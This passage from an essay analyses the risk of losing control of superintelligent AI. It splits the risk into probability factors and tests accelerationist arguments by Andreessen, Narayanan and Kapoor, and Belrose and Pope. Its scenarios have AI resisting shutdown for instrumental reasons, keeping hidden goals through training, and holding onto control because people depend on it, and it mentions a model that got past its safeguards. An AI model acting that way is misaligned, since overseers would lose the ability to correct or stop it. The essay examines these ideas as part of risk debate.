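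O is often missing from discussions of how clever AI will become. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a Reboot essay that calls the claim "AI might kill us all if it becomes too powerful" a sleight of hand, because it hides other conditions, such as whether people decide to give AI direct access to power grids, utilities and computing resources. The essay is right that these are choices, but an accelerationist who expects AI to run much of the economy has already predicted that people will choose to give it such access.

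The formula covers only the route to disaster that most critics have in mind. It leaves out cases where a system is obedient but people can't correct it because they no longer understand it. The product is therefore a lower bound on the full risk, which is higher if such a case is possible.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose an accelerationist puts P(S) at 0.9 and the total risk at 0.001. His other three factors must multiply to about 0.0011, which makes them about 0.10 each if they are equal. A capability sceptic who puts P(S) at only 0.005 and the conditional risk at 0.2 also gets a total of 0.001.

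| | P(S) | P(O given S) | P(G given S, O) | P(F given S, O, G) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | 0.9 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Sceptic | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Sceptic after a breakthrough | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Suppose an AI then develops its own successor without human help, and the sceptic raises P(S) to 0.5. Her estimate of the total risk rises a hundredfold to 0.10, though her views on how dangerous superintelligence would be have not changed. The accelerationist, like Ben earlier, gets no such warning. Even if he became certain that superintelligence was coming, his estimate would only rise from 0.0010 to 0.0011, so he would need to watch for news about the other factors. The OpenAI model that got past its safeguards in September 2026 is weak evidence that AI systems do things their developers reject. OpenAI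 could still stop it, which is weak evidence that correction works, at least on systems of that ability.

An average of 0.10 may not sound extreme, but it becomes harder to defend once we fill in individual factors. An accelerationist who expects a superintelligence to get wide power to act might put O at 0.9. If he also thinks its aims are as likely to be acceptable as not, G is 0.5. To keep his total at 0.001, he must then put F at about 0.0025, which means he expects people to correct a powerful, uncooperative superintelligence in 399 cases out of 400.

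### Doubt about one's own argument

An accelerationist might say that he has an argument which makes the risk tiny. He then has to consider whether the argument is wrong. Suppose he has what he takes to be a proof that superintelligence would be safe, and he is 95% confident in it. If the proof fails, superintelligence might still turn out to be safe, so let the conditional risk in that case be 0.2, the sceptic's figure. His total risk is then at least

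0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009

This is nine times the 0.001 he stated, even assuming the risk is zero when the proof is sound. To get back to 0.001 without changing the 0.2, he would need to be about 99.4% confident in his proof. Few people could justify that much confidence in an argument about machines that don't exist yet.

In a January 2023 post, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere makes the same distinction between the probability an argument gives and the probability a person should hold, all things considered. His example of an argument that seems sound is the case for a land value tax. The supply of land is fixed, so taxing it should not distort anyone's decisions. But someone has to estimate what the land is worth, and that estimate can be wrong.

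Sempere uses the distinction against people who are sure of doom. He recalls meeting someone who gave AI catastrophe a 96% chance by 2070, and he thinks even 70% or 80% is probably wrong. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that implies a 90% risk, is 70% confident in it, and would put the risk at 10% without it. His overall estimate should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Doubt about arguments moves extreme estimates, high or low, toward the middle. Sempere's own estimates were about 10% for doom and about 40% for advanced power-seeking AI becoming feasible by 2070. If both figures cover the same period, they imply that the risk of doom, given that such AI becomes feasible, is roughly a quarter.

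Someone who puts the risk at exactly zero has a harder position to defend. The risk is a product of probabilities, which is zero only if one of them is zero, so he must hold that superintelligence cannot be built or that one of the later steps is impossible. He must also have no doubt about his reasons, unless he thinks the risk would be zero even if they were mistaken. Evidence could never raise his estimate in the normal way, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability by a number that reflects the new evidence, so zero stays zero. An accelerationist who says "zero" in conversation probably means "too small to bother with", and it is fairer to read him that way.

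### What the arithmetic can get wrong

The formula is valid if each factor takes full account of the steps before it. People find this hard and tend to estimate each step as if it were separate, which can make the risk look much too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that companies race carelessly, in which case each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of going wrong. If they are careful instead, each step has only a 1% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has about a 10% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the averages gives a conditional risk of about 0.1%. But nearly all the danger lies in the careless case, where the steps go wrong together, so the true figure is about 7.3%, or 75 times as high.

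Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can also overstate the risk. Suppose half of all superintelligent systems would have unacceptable aims and half would get wide power. Multiplying these gives 0.25. But if overseers test systems and give power mainly to those that pass, perhaps only a tenth of the powerful ones have unacceptable aims, and the correct figure for these two steps is 0.05. An accelerationist could reasonably argue that firms treat new products this way, but the argument depends on the tests catching systems that have unacceptable aims and are trying to pass.

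Writers on AI risk disagree about whether multiplying the probabilities of separate stages understates the danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method, which Sempere notes tends to give lower estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI regards it as biased. Sempere replies that disaster may require several things to go wrong, so a low estimate may be correct. He recommends giving some probability to each explanation, though he leans towards the view that several steps are needed. The two sides disagree about how the steps are connected, so multiplying more carefully can't settle the matter.

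A more basic objection is that invented probabilities prove very little. No one has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate how often correction fails. "Wide power to act" is also vague enough that two readers with the same expectations might put O at 0.3 and 0.8. Events may not settle who was right either, because ten years without a catastrophe would barely favour someone who gave it a 0.002% chance over someone who gave it a 2% chance.

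This objection is valid for the sceptic's 0.2, which I could have set at 0.02 or 0.6. It helps the accelerationist less, because "near zero" is also a claim about probability. If nobody can estimate the risk, he can't know that it is tiny. He can use the arithmetic to work out what else he has to believe to keep his conclusion.

### Who has to prove what

Accelerationists often say that the people who predict catastrophe should have to prove it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complain that their critics have no standard argument for them to answer. The nearest thing they found was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They say it offers "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence.

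This is a fair demand to make of a book with that title. But showing that the book fails to prove near-certain doom only removes one reason for thinking the risk is high. It doesn't show that the risk is near zero. An accelerationist who had no view before reading the book should still have no view after rejecting it, which is different from being confident that nothing will go wrong.

Another version of the demand is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Capability sceptics can use this principle against the forecast of superintelligence. Accelerationists who share the forecast can't, so they have to say that the extraordinary claim is that humans will lose control. Whether that claim is extraordinary depends on what we compare superintelligence with. People have kept nearly all their inventions under control, which suggests a low risk, but less intelligent animals have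 rarely kept control of their dealings with humans, which suggests a high one. Superintelligence resembles both cases in some ways, but neither closely enough to settle the question.

Sceptics also ask for a detailed account of how a superintelligence would escape control. The request is reasonable but hard to satisfy, because a system cleverer than us might do things we would not think of. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can predict that he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison supports a high value for F, the chance that correction fails. The pessimist still has to argue that O and G are high, because the comparison assumes that the players are opponents and that both have pieces on the board.

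Sempere gives accelerationists a better excuse for not having a full reply. He suspects that a small, clever community has spent years developing arguments for the danger, while people who found the idea absurd worked on other things. Nobody may have written down the strongest case for calm, which is a good reason not to treat victory in debate as proof that pessimists are right. The excuse helps a casual doubter more than a movement with its own manifestos, podcasts and advisers in Washington, which has had the time and money to make its case.

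The burden of proof may also differ between belief and law. An accelerationist can say that governments should not restrict a technology until someone has shown it is dangerous, but he could follow that rule and still admit that he doesn't know how large the danger is.

I think it's fairest to expect anyone who makes a confident claim to support it. That applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict near-certain disaster, and equally to an accelerationist who claims near-certain safety by putting the risk at one in a thousand. Someone who says only that the risk is serious enough to investigate needs a much weaker argument.

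### Which reply attacks which factor

An accelerationist can lower the total risk by arguing for a lower value of any of the four factors. The table starts from his own forecast, P(S) = 0.9, and the sceptic's values for the other three, which give a total of 0.18. The last column shows how low each factor would have to be to bring the total down to 0.001 if the other three stayed the same.

| Reply | Factor it attacks | Value needed |
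|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks will slow AI down | S, or O | 0.005 for S, or 0.0044 for O |
| AI will have no goals of its own, or good ones | G | 0.0028 |
| Markets and rival AIs will keep any system in check | F | 0.0028 |
| Humans will merge with AI | Mainly F | 0.0028 |
| The danger is worth accepting | None | None |

A single reply would have to be almost certainly right to answer the charge, but several moderately good replies could answer it together if they don't all fail for the same reason.

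Andreessen has used more than one of them. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly because they overlook "the messy reality of 8 billion people". If he means that superintelligence will take decades, he has lowered S and become a kind of capability sceptic. If he means that people will be slow to let AI run things, he has lowered O. In Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he says that AI is best understood as code. This is an attack on G if he means that code cannot want anything.

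The merger reply is harder to classify. If people could enhance their own minds with AI, they might keep up with the systems they oversee, and F would fall. But if humans and AI became impossible to tell apart, nobody could say whether humans had lost control, and the reply would change the question instead of lowering the risk.

An accelerationist can accept the danger without disputing any of the four factors. They can agree that the total is 0.18 and argue that the benefits are worth the risk, or that a world run by machines would be no loss.

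## Whether the same forecast is used for benefits and for dangers

A person can give coherent probabilities and still assume a more capable AI when he discusses cures than when he discusses dangers. For example, an accelerationist might expect AI to cure Alzheimer's disease within ten years, but call the fear of losing control silly because AI only predicts the next word. He shouldn't promise the cure unless predicting the next word is enough to achieve it, in which case it may also be enough to cause harm.

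### How to run the test

A reader can test whether a speaker applies the same forecast to benefits and dangers by listing the benefits he promises and the abilities each one requires, such as planning, research, persuasion or acting without supervision. The reader can then ask what else an AI with those abilities could do.

To cure Alzheimer's, an AI would have to work out why brain cells die, design molecules that keep them alive and learn from failed trials. An AI that knew this much about the brain could probably also design a nerve poison. Scientists could supervise a single project by reading each proposal before they mixed any chemicals. But someone who promises a million such projects at once is also assuming that AI will do much of the work unsupervised, because scientists could not read every proposal.

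The test is about what an AI could do, which may differ from what it would do. Locksmiths could burgle most houses in their towns, but few do. So an accelerationist can pass by granting that AI will have dangerous abilities and explaining why it would not misuse them, or why people would stop it. He fails if he says AI will be too weak to do harm while promising benefits that only a strong AI could deliver.

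Pessimists can also use different forecasts for benefits and dangers. Someone who says that AI will never be reliable enough to run a hospital, but may soon overthrow a government, needs to explain the difference. Alexandr Wang of Meta, in the November post quoted by Common Dreams, expects AI to end up "vastly outperforming the best humans", and he derives both the progress and the possible loss of control from the same forecast.

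### What Andreessen promised

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) lists many benefits of AI. The table groups the main ones and shows the abilities they seem to require.

| Promised benefit | Abilities it requires | What else they would permit |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor for every child and an adviser for every adult | Detailed knowledge of the person, persuasion | Manipulating people who trust it |
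| Better decisions by generals and political leaders | Strategic planning, predicting opponents | Planning around its own overseers |
| New medicines and, eventually, cures for all diseases | Original research in biology | Designing biological weapons |
| Much faster growth in productivity | Skill at most jobs, access to firms' computer systems | Disrupting services that people depend on |

The table leaves out acting without supervision because Andreessen seldom promised it in 2023. In most of his examples a person works with an AI. A commander, for instance, hears its advice and then gives the order himself. Andreessen also mentions interstellar travel, and it is harder to imagine people checking every step toward that, but he gives no date for it.

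The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, accuses Andreessen of a different double standard: he calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when promising tutors but treats it as only code when discussing the danger. Andreessen could reply that a tutor can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but then an AI could also behave harmfully without feeling malice, so its lack of feelings would not make it safe.

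By 2026 Andreessen was describing AI that does far more on its own. In May he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had become "as smart as a person" about three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. He also said that it nearly always gave him better answers than the experts he could ask. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports his prediction that a single programmer will one day manage thousands of bots, arranged in ranks like a company's staff. He expected bots to be used on a similar scale in writing, medicine and law.

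One person can't supervise that many bots closely. If 1,000 bots each make 50 decisions a day, an overseer who works for eight hours has about half a second for each decision. The overseer could still set rules, check a sample or use other software to look for mistakes, but the bots would make most decisions on their own. Andreessen's promises therefore require all four abilities in the test, so he can't dismiss the danger by saying that AI will lack them.

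### Contradiction, change of mind or one steady view

In April 2026, a month before he spoke to Rogan, Andreessen said in Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly. In the same interview, he says that AI will keep improving rapidly and that self-improving AI has begun to work. But he disagrees with researchers who have spent their lives in laboratories and who, he thinks, forget how 8 billion people and their institutions behave.

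His examples are all American. He says that a hairdresser in California needs 900 hours of training to get a licence, and that about a third of the economy has a similar requirement. Only 25,000 people work on the docks, but the dockworkers' union went on strike and won promises that employers would not automate further. He calls the public schools a "literal government monopoly" and sees no chance of AI changing their classrooms.

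This does not contradict the 2023 essay. Andreessen wrote then that AI's progress would accelerate "if we let it", and he gave no timetable for the tutors or the cures. A person can think a technology will eventually bring great benefits while expecting schools and hospitals to adopt it slowly.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about this either. In March 2023, three months before the essay, he argued that AI could not cause mass unemployment because AI was "already illegal" across most of the economy. Fortune (2023) traces the argument to a 2017 talk, in which he separated fast sectors, where software drives prices down, from slow ones such as health care, education and construction. The listing for a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) shows that his firm re-released this conversation about the essay in January 2026. That is weak evidence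 that he still stands by the essay, since firms often re-release old podcasts.

So the most plausible reading is that he has always thought that AI will be able to do nearly everything he promised, but that how soon it does so will depend on laws and habits. His promise of a tutor for "every child" still fits poorly with this view. He could say that parents will buy tutors for home use, or that new private schools will provide them, but then many children might wait a long time. Fortune (2025) quotes an even more dramatic claim, that things that once cost $100 could sell for a penny. He was describing what would follow if productivity surged, so he can consistently add that regulation may prevent the surge, but listeners who remember only the predicted price drop will expect more than he has forecast.

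Andreessen's view of pace is consistent, but it gives him little reason to be calm about controlling AI. He sees the unions and licensing boards he describes as obstacles and would like them weakened. He told his interviewers that society will be "lucky" if it adopts AI quickly, and that the alternative is stagnation. If these obstacles protect people from dangerous AI, removing them increases the danger, and an accelerationist who wants them gone needs some other protection to replace them.

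### Altman and Sacks

In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz dismisses Sam Altman's assurances that daily life will change little after superintelligence. Those assurances seem hard to reconcile with Altman's larger promises. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and he has since said that AGI will accelerate research. One of Andreessen's interviewers also recalled Altman talking about rethinking the social contract, which would be strange if he expected people to live much as before.

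But "little change" is vague. Mowshowitz suggests a comparison with 1926, when people also went to work, ate dinner and argued with their relatives. If Altman means only that people will still do these things in a century, he can also expect AI to cure cancer. His remarks describe ordinary life if things go well, so they don't imply that he thinks superintelligence is safe. His November proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities makes sense only if he thinks superhuman abilities could be dangerous. If he uses a weaker forecast anywhere, he uses it to describe AI's effects on daily life.

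David Sacks talks less about cures than about beating China. If losing the race would be a disaster, AI must be powerful enough to give the winner a large economic or military advantage. It would be a double standard to also say that AI is too weak to escape human control, but Sacks hasn't said that in his statements since 2025. He has granted that losing control is a legitimate worry, and the disobedient superintelligence he described in December 2026 would be at least as powerful as the one he wants America to build first. He disagrees with the pessimists about how likely loss of control is and about their motives, and the test can't settle either question.

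### The bottleneck reply

An accelerationist can defend his calm by saying that intelligence is only one of the things that limit change. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two of them spent on thinking and eight on trials and building a factory. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the ten years to eight, which makes the process only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

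1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* grows, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). A superintelligence would therefore have to shorten the trials and the building work too, and trials are hard to shorten for the reason Pinker gave.

AI could also help researchers run many experiments side by side as thinking becomes plentiful, a point Mowshowitz quotes from Jack Gallagher. A firm that now tests one drug over eight years might test a hundred in that time, so patients would get many more drugs after the same wait. But a hundred trials need a hundred times as many patients, nurses and doses, and the AI would have to persuade people to provide them.

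Institutions can be slower still. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world as people learned to use them. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. For AI that writes code, the method is the language model and the product is a code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone may have software tailored to them. He warns that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

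Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist, applies a similar argument to growth, which he thinks has limits that more intelligence would not remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change the world). An AI that can plan a merger cannot carry one out until somebody gives it access to the company's accounts and authority to sign. In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to limit an AI's power, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves oddly, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

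The pair still hold their view. They published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025, and are expanding the essay into a book. The guide tells readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may have misunderstood the argument, since one product should not change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute the argument. It would be stronger evidence against their forecast if firms began handing important decisions to AI within months of each new release, because the forecast is about how people adopt and control the technology.

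Critics of the "normal technology" view disagree about how much its proponents have conceded. Thompson, writing in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), stresses that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and asks what human minds would have left to do if AI took over most decisions even from Tim Cook, who ran Apple for many years. Narayanan seems to allow for that much automation. If he does, his "normal" future includes systems that many people would call superintelligent.

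An accelerationist can't adopt the whole thesis, though. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence "incoherent". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 has already rejected that part. He can still use their account of slow adoption if he shows that it would hold for a machine better than people at selling products, drafting laws and finding ways round regulations.

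### Superintelligence without omnipotence

Many arguments about bottlenecks are disagreements about what "superintelligence" means. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. Another commentator, Adi, accuses AI-safety writers of predicting a system that is merely better than us and then reasoning as if it could do anything.

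Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks the reverse mistake is more common. People correctly point out that a superintelligence could not do everything, then conclude that it would be an ordinary technology, even though its limits may lie far above anything humans have reached. The writer Ramez Naam endorsed a post saying that no AI, however good, could turn lead into gold. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this is entirely feasible, and Mowshowitz adds that scientists did it in 2025, though at a ridiculous cost.

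Given Lee's distinction, a reader can reasonably reject some stories about doom, such as those that require an AI to design a working nanorobot without a single experiment. The distinction is a weaker objection to the argument from losing control, which requires only that AI be better than its overseers at the work on which control depends. Mowshowitz illustrates this with James Bond. Nobody knows whether Q's latest gadget would work, but Bond shoots well, and on most missions his gun would be enough.

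### How much safety slowness provides

If bottlenecks hold back the dangers, they also hold back many of the benefits. An accelerationist who expects hospitals to take thirty years to trust AI should not promise cures for most diseases within ten. Andreessen accepts this, on the steady reading of his view. Others say that delaying AI will cause deaths because cures are close, but also that catastrophe is far off because the world changes slowly. They need to explain why the trials, factories and regulators that would delay a catastrophe would not delay the cures.

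Bottlenecks also affect speed more clearly than they affect the final outcome. Consider step O, at which a superintelligence gets wide power to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this happening in any year is 20% without bottlenecks and 5% with them. Bottlenecks then reduce the probability that it happens within ten years from 89% to 40%, but the probability within twenty years is still 64%. An accelerationist who relied on this reply alone would need O to be 0.0044. Keeping it that low over twenty years would require a chance of about 1 in 4,500 each year, which few people who expect AI to run much of the economy can believe.

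The extra years are still worth having if people use them well. Engineers could learn from small failures, regulators could hire people who understand the systems, and firms could test their circuit breakers before anything important depended on them. Slow adoption would then not only postpone O but also lower F, the chance that attempts to correct an AI fail. This is the best form of the bottleneck reply, and it supports spending heavily on safety in the meantime. But it assumes that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, which might hide their failures better.

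Competition could gradually reduce the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz expects organisations that rely more on superintelligent AI to outcompete those that rely on it less. A law firm that reads every document its AI drafts may lose clients to one that doesn't. Licensing rules would slow this in law and medicine, but would do so much less inside an AI company, where the first self-improving systems would probably run.

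### Dangers that need fewer steps

Critics of the bottleneck reply say that bottlenecks hold back benefits more than dangers. A new medicine has to pass through laboratories, regulators, factories and doctors before it helps anyone, and any of these can stop it. A computer attack like the one agents carried out on Hugging Face in July needs no one's approval, only a computer and a connection.

Andreessen himself describes this asymmetry in the April interview. He says a fake online person costs very little to create and is hard to detect, and an attack drone is cheap to launch but expensive to stop. He wants better defences, including cryptographic proof that an internet user is human. But if the bottlenecks are as bad as he says, they will delay those defences more than they delay the people sending bots.

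Two episodes from late 2026 show how this can happen. In October someone leaked news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, a day before a fix was ready. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, expected the flaw to doom many neglected sites, because an attacker needs to write only one program while every site's owner has to install the repair. *AI #197* reports that in December eight large technology firms joined the American government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Banks, hospitals and phone makers would have to replace software they have used for years. In both episodes defenders depend on the slow kind of change that Andreessen complains about, although neither involves an AI escaping control.

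The accelerationist can reply that breaking into a computer is very different from ruling the world. An AI that wanted to keep power against human opposition would need electricity, chips and repairs, and people run power stations and chip factories. Harmful plans also need testing. Someone designing a virus can't be sure how it will spread without laboratory work, which takes time and may attract attention. Defenders can automate too, so software fixes that now take weeks might take minutes.

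The bottlenecks this reply describes make a sudden takeover less likely, particularly one in which an AI has to build its own factories. They are less of an obstacle if people keep the machines running for the AI, which they might do because it pays them, because it has convinced them, or because their hospitals and banks would stop without it. Such an AI would need no robots to resist correction, since the workers who could switch it off would have good reasons not to. Reaching that position through ordinary adoption would take years, which would give people time to notice, but an accelerationist who wants AI in every hospital and bank as soon as possible is trying to shorten that time.

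## The reply that AI will have no goals of its own, or good ones

An accelerationist who wants the bottlenecks removed can still be calm if he thinks a superintelligence would have no reason to resist correction. On this view, people could change its instructions whenever they liked, even if it ran every hospital and bank in the country. This reply is a case for lowering G, the chance that a powerful system pursues aims its overseers reject. For the reply to be enough on its own, G would have to fall to about 0.3%.

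Some optimists say that AI is a tool with no goals of its own, others that training will give it the goals we choose, and others that a mind much cleverer than ours would also be kinder. The first claim contradicts the other two, which both assume that AI will have goals.

### AI as a tool that wants nothing

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it mistakes AI for a different kind of thing. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to, whereas AI is only mathematics and code. He concludes that AI "doesn't have goals" and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

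In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor who shares all of Andreessen's hopes for AI complains that Andreessen says nothing else about alignment itself. Much of Andreessen's surrounding passage concerns the motives of the people who worry. He does ask them what evidence would falsify their hypothesis, a good question that also applies to his own claim. If "AI has no goals" is testable, it should at least mean that an AI will not pursue things nobody asked for by means its instructions forbid.

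Andreessen is right that no language model descends from ancestors that survived by running away from predators, so we have no reason to expect one to inherit a fear of death. But training can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Developers give an AI agent tasks, score the results and adjust it so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. After enough rounds, the agent keeps trying and looks for another route when the first one fails, although nobody wrote these habits into it line by line. Knowing that an AI is code therefore tells us little about whether it will be dangerous. Yudkowsky compared the process to "growing an organism" on Making Sense, the podcast of the writer Sam Harris.

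Andreessen debated Harris on 28 June 2023, and *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists evolution and the alignment problem among their topics. In a 2016 talk, Harris had already answered the point about killer robots. People don't hate ants, he said, but they destroy an anthill without a second thought when they want to build there. But the builders in this example already want something, so the example doesn't show that an AI could have goals. A critic of Andreessen still has to find something in a machine that would guide its actions as the desire for a building guides the builders.

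### Goals without a mind

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has something like a goal. When its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, as a person determined to win would. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that whether Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how the reader defines the word.

An essay in The Hinternet objects to that answer. It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of first predicting that AI will develop malign intentions, then retreating to the claim that it doesn't matter whether AI has any. The essay argues that much of their case makes sense only if the machines wake up, and that whether they do will affect how they behave.

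Consciousness makes no difference to who wins at chess, so a system can pursue a goal without it. The objection is stronger for lasting aims. The chess program Stockfish stops pursuing a win when the game ends, and it never tries to prevent anyone from closing it. Perhaps only a conscious being can form an aim, carry it from one task to the next and defend it against change. If so, a weaker version of Andreessen's argument would survive, in which AI pursues the goals we set but never has any of its own. But nobody has shown that lasting aims require consciousness, and a program could save a goal in a file and reload it for each new task without being conscious.

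Optimists disagree about whether AI has an inner life. Andreessen is calm because he thinks it has none, but Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also comments on AI, thinks it is conscious and has a favorable view of it. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, Shapira (2026) interviews him about this and about his February post predicting superintelligence by 2027. Israetel still rates the risk of catastrophe as low, which makes him a clearer example than Kaplan or Sosin of someone who expects superintelligence soon and isn't afraid.

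### Why borrowed goals may be enough

An AI that has only the goals people give it can still cause trouble, according to a claim called instrumental convergence. The claim is that the same few things are useful for almost any final goal, including staying in operation, having more resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it.

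On Making Sense, Soares illustrated this with an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made popular: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." A robot sent for coffee can't bring it if someone switches the robot off on the way, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, though it has no fear of death and nobody told it to protect itself.

The strength of this reason depends on the task. A robot with five minutes to bring one cup gains nothing by seizing a power station. It would gain more if its aim were to make a company as profitable as possible, because that aim has no natural end. Accelerationists hope to hand this sort of work over to AI.

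An AI need not take every step that would help it achieve its goal. A robot designed to bring its owner coffee, but to put obeying him first, would let him switch it off. Instrumental convergence is therefore dangerous only if developers do not build in such a restraint, or if the restraint fails under pressure.

### Training as a source of good aims

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their November 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that developers would succeed in controlling AI. They compared how we control AI with how we control people. Parents can't read or directly adjust a child's brain. They can only reward, punish and set an example, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, choose everything it sees in training, repeat a test thousands of times and undo a change that goes wrong.

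Belrose and Pope also thought that training would tend to remove secret plots. The usual method adjusts each part of a model in whichever direction improves the model's score. A part used to plan a betrayal contributes nothing to the score, so training should gradually put it to better use. Even if future AI thought too fast for people to supervise, they argued, it would be easy to instil our values in it.

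Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, welcomes their essay as a serious argument but is far more pessimistic than they are. He points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain's reward system doesn't erase it. Belrose replied by asking how anyone knows the brain isn't erasing such desires, since that system partly produced the desires we have.

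Byrnes's other example is harder to answer. Someone lying in bed can work out something important about string theory just by thinking. If an AI could learn this way, developers who controlled everything it saw would still not control everything it came to believe or want. This is a much bigger problem for systems that keep learning while they work than for a model whose training ends before its release.

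Others doubt that access to a model's numbers gives as much control as Belrose and Pope think. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* agrees that this access is a reason for hope, but says there is a huge gap between having the numbers and understanding what they do. Engineers can change any of a model's billions of numbers without knowing which of them, if any, hold a plan. Critics also say that training rewards answers that human graders like, and that a system could give such answers while having goals the graders would object to if they understood it.

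The two camps also draw opposite lessons from human evolution. Many pessimists expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. They say this happened to humans, because evolution selected our ancestors for having children and we then invented contraception. Pope disputed the comparison in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. He argued that evolution could not pass on what each of our ancestors learned during life, and that humans leapt ahead once culture let them hand knowledge down. AI training already builds on everything a model has learned, so he expected no similar leap.

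Soares still relies on the comparison. In 2025 the host of Clearer Thinking put to him the most familiar evidence for optimism, that chatbots do roughly what people want the vast majority of the time. Soares replied that small deviations in a weak AI can become very large when it gets smarter. A ship sailing one degree off course is 17 metres out after a kilometre and 17 kilometres out after a thousand.

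A navigator would check the ship's position and correct its course long before then, and each new model gives developers a similar chance to notice what is going wrong. The disagreement is about whether developers can still see the error once the AI is better than they are at telling when it is being tested.

The sides still disagree after three years of experience with much more capable models. In 2026 Israetel was still arguing that things would turn out well, in a debate that covered whether current AIs are moral, while Shapira had recently interviewed Byrnes under a title that gave his probability of doom as 90%. Belrose and Pope had put the risk of extinction at 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". That is ten times the total of 0.001 used earlier for an accelerationist, and it leaves out cases in which humans lose control but survive. An accelerationist can cite their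 essay to argue that the risk is low, but not that it is close to zero.

### Whether greater intelligence improves morals

Yudkowsky used to think that a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it so. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because 150,000 people were dying every day and it could prevent those deaths. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to hasten its arrival. He reasoned that if some things are truly right, a superintelligence will be better than us at finding out what they are, and will then do them. If nothing is truly right, he thought, no outcome is worse than any other.

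In a series of essays in 2008, he described how he gave this up. Once he began to plan for the possibility that there was no objective morality for an AI to discover, he could no longer assume that the AI would work out what was right for itself. He came to see a powerful AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes its design picks out, with no separate mind inside it to review the design and object. If the design picks out the wrong outcomes, a more intelligent system reaches them sooner. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, says that Yudkowsky "defected from the optimists' camp". His institute, which later became MIRI, began as an attempt to get superintelligence built quickly and is now the organisation furthest from Andreessen's camp.

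His new view resembles what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of ability can go with almost any final aim. For example, if someone reversed the scoring in a chess program so that it tried to get checkmated, it would still examine as many moves as before and predict their results just as well.

The thesis is that a brilliant AI could have terrible aims. Pessimists who treat it as a prediction that developers are likely to build one overstate it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people praising kindness and condemning cruelty, so a model may pick up something like our values from the same text that gives it its abilities. That would result from how we happen to make AI, and it would support Belrose and Pope more than the young Yudkowsky.

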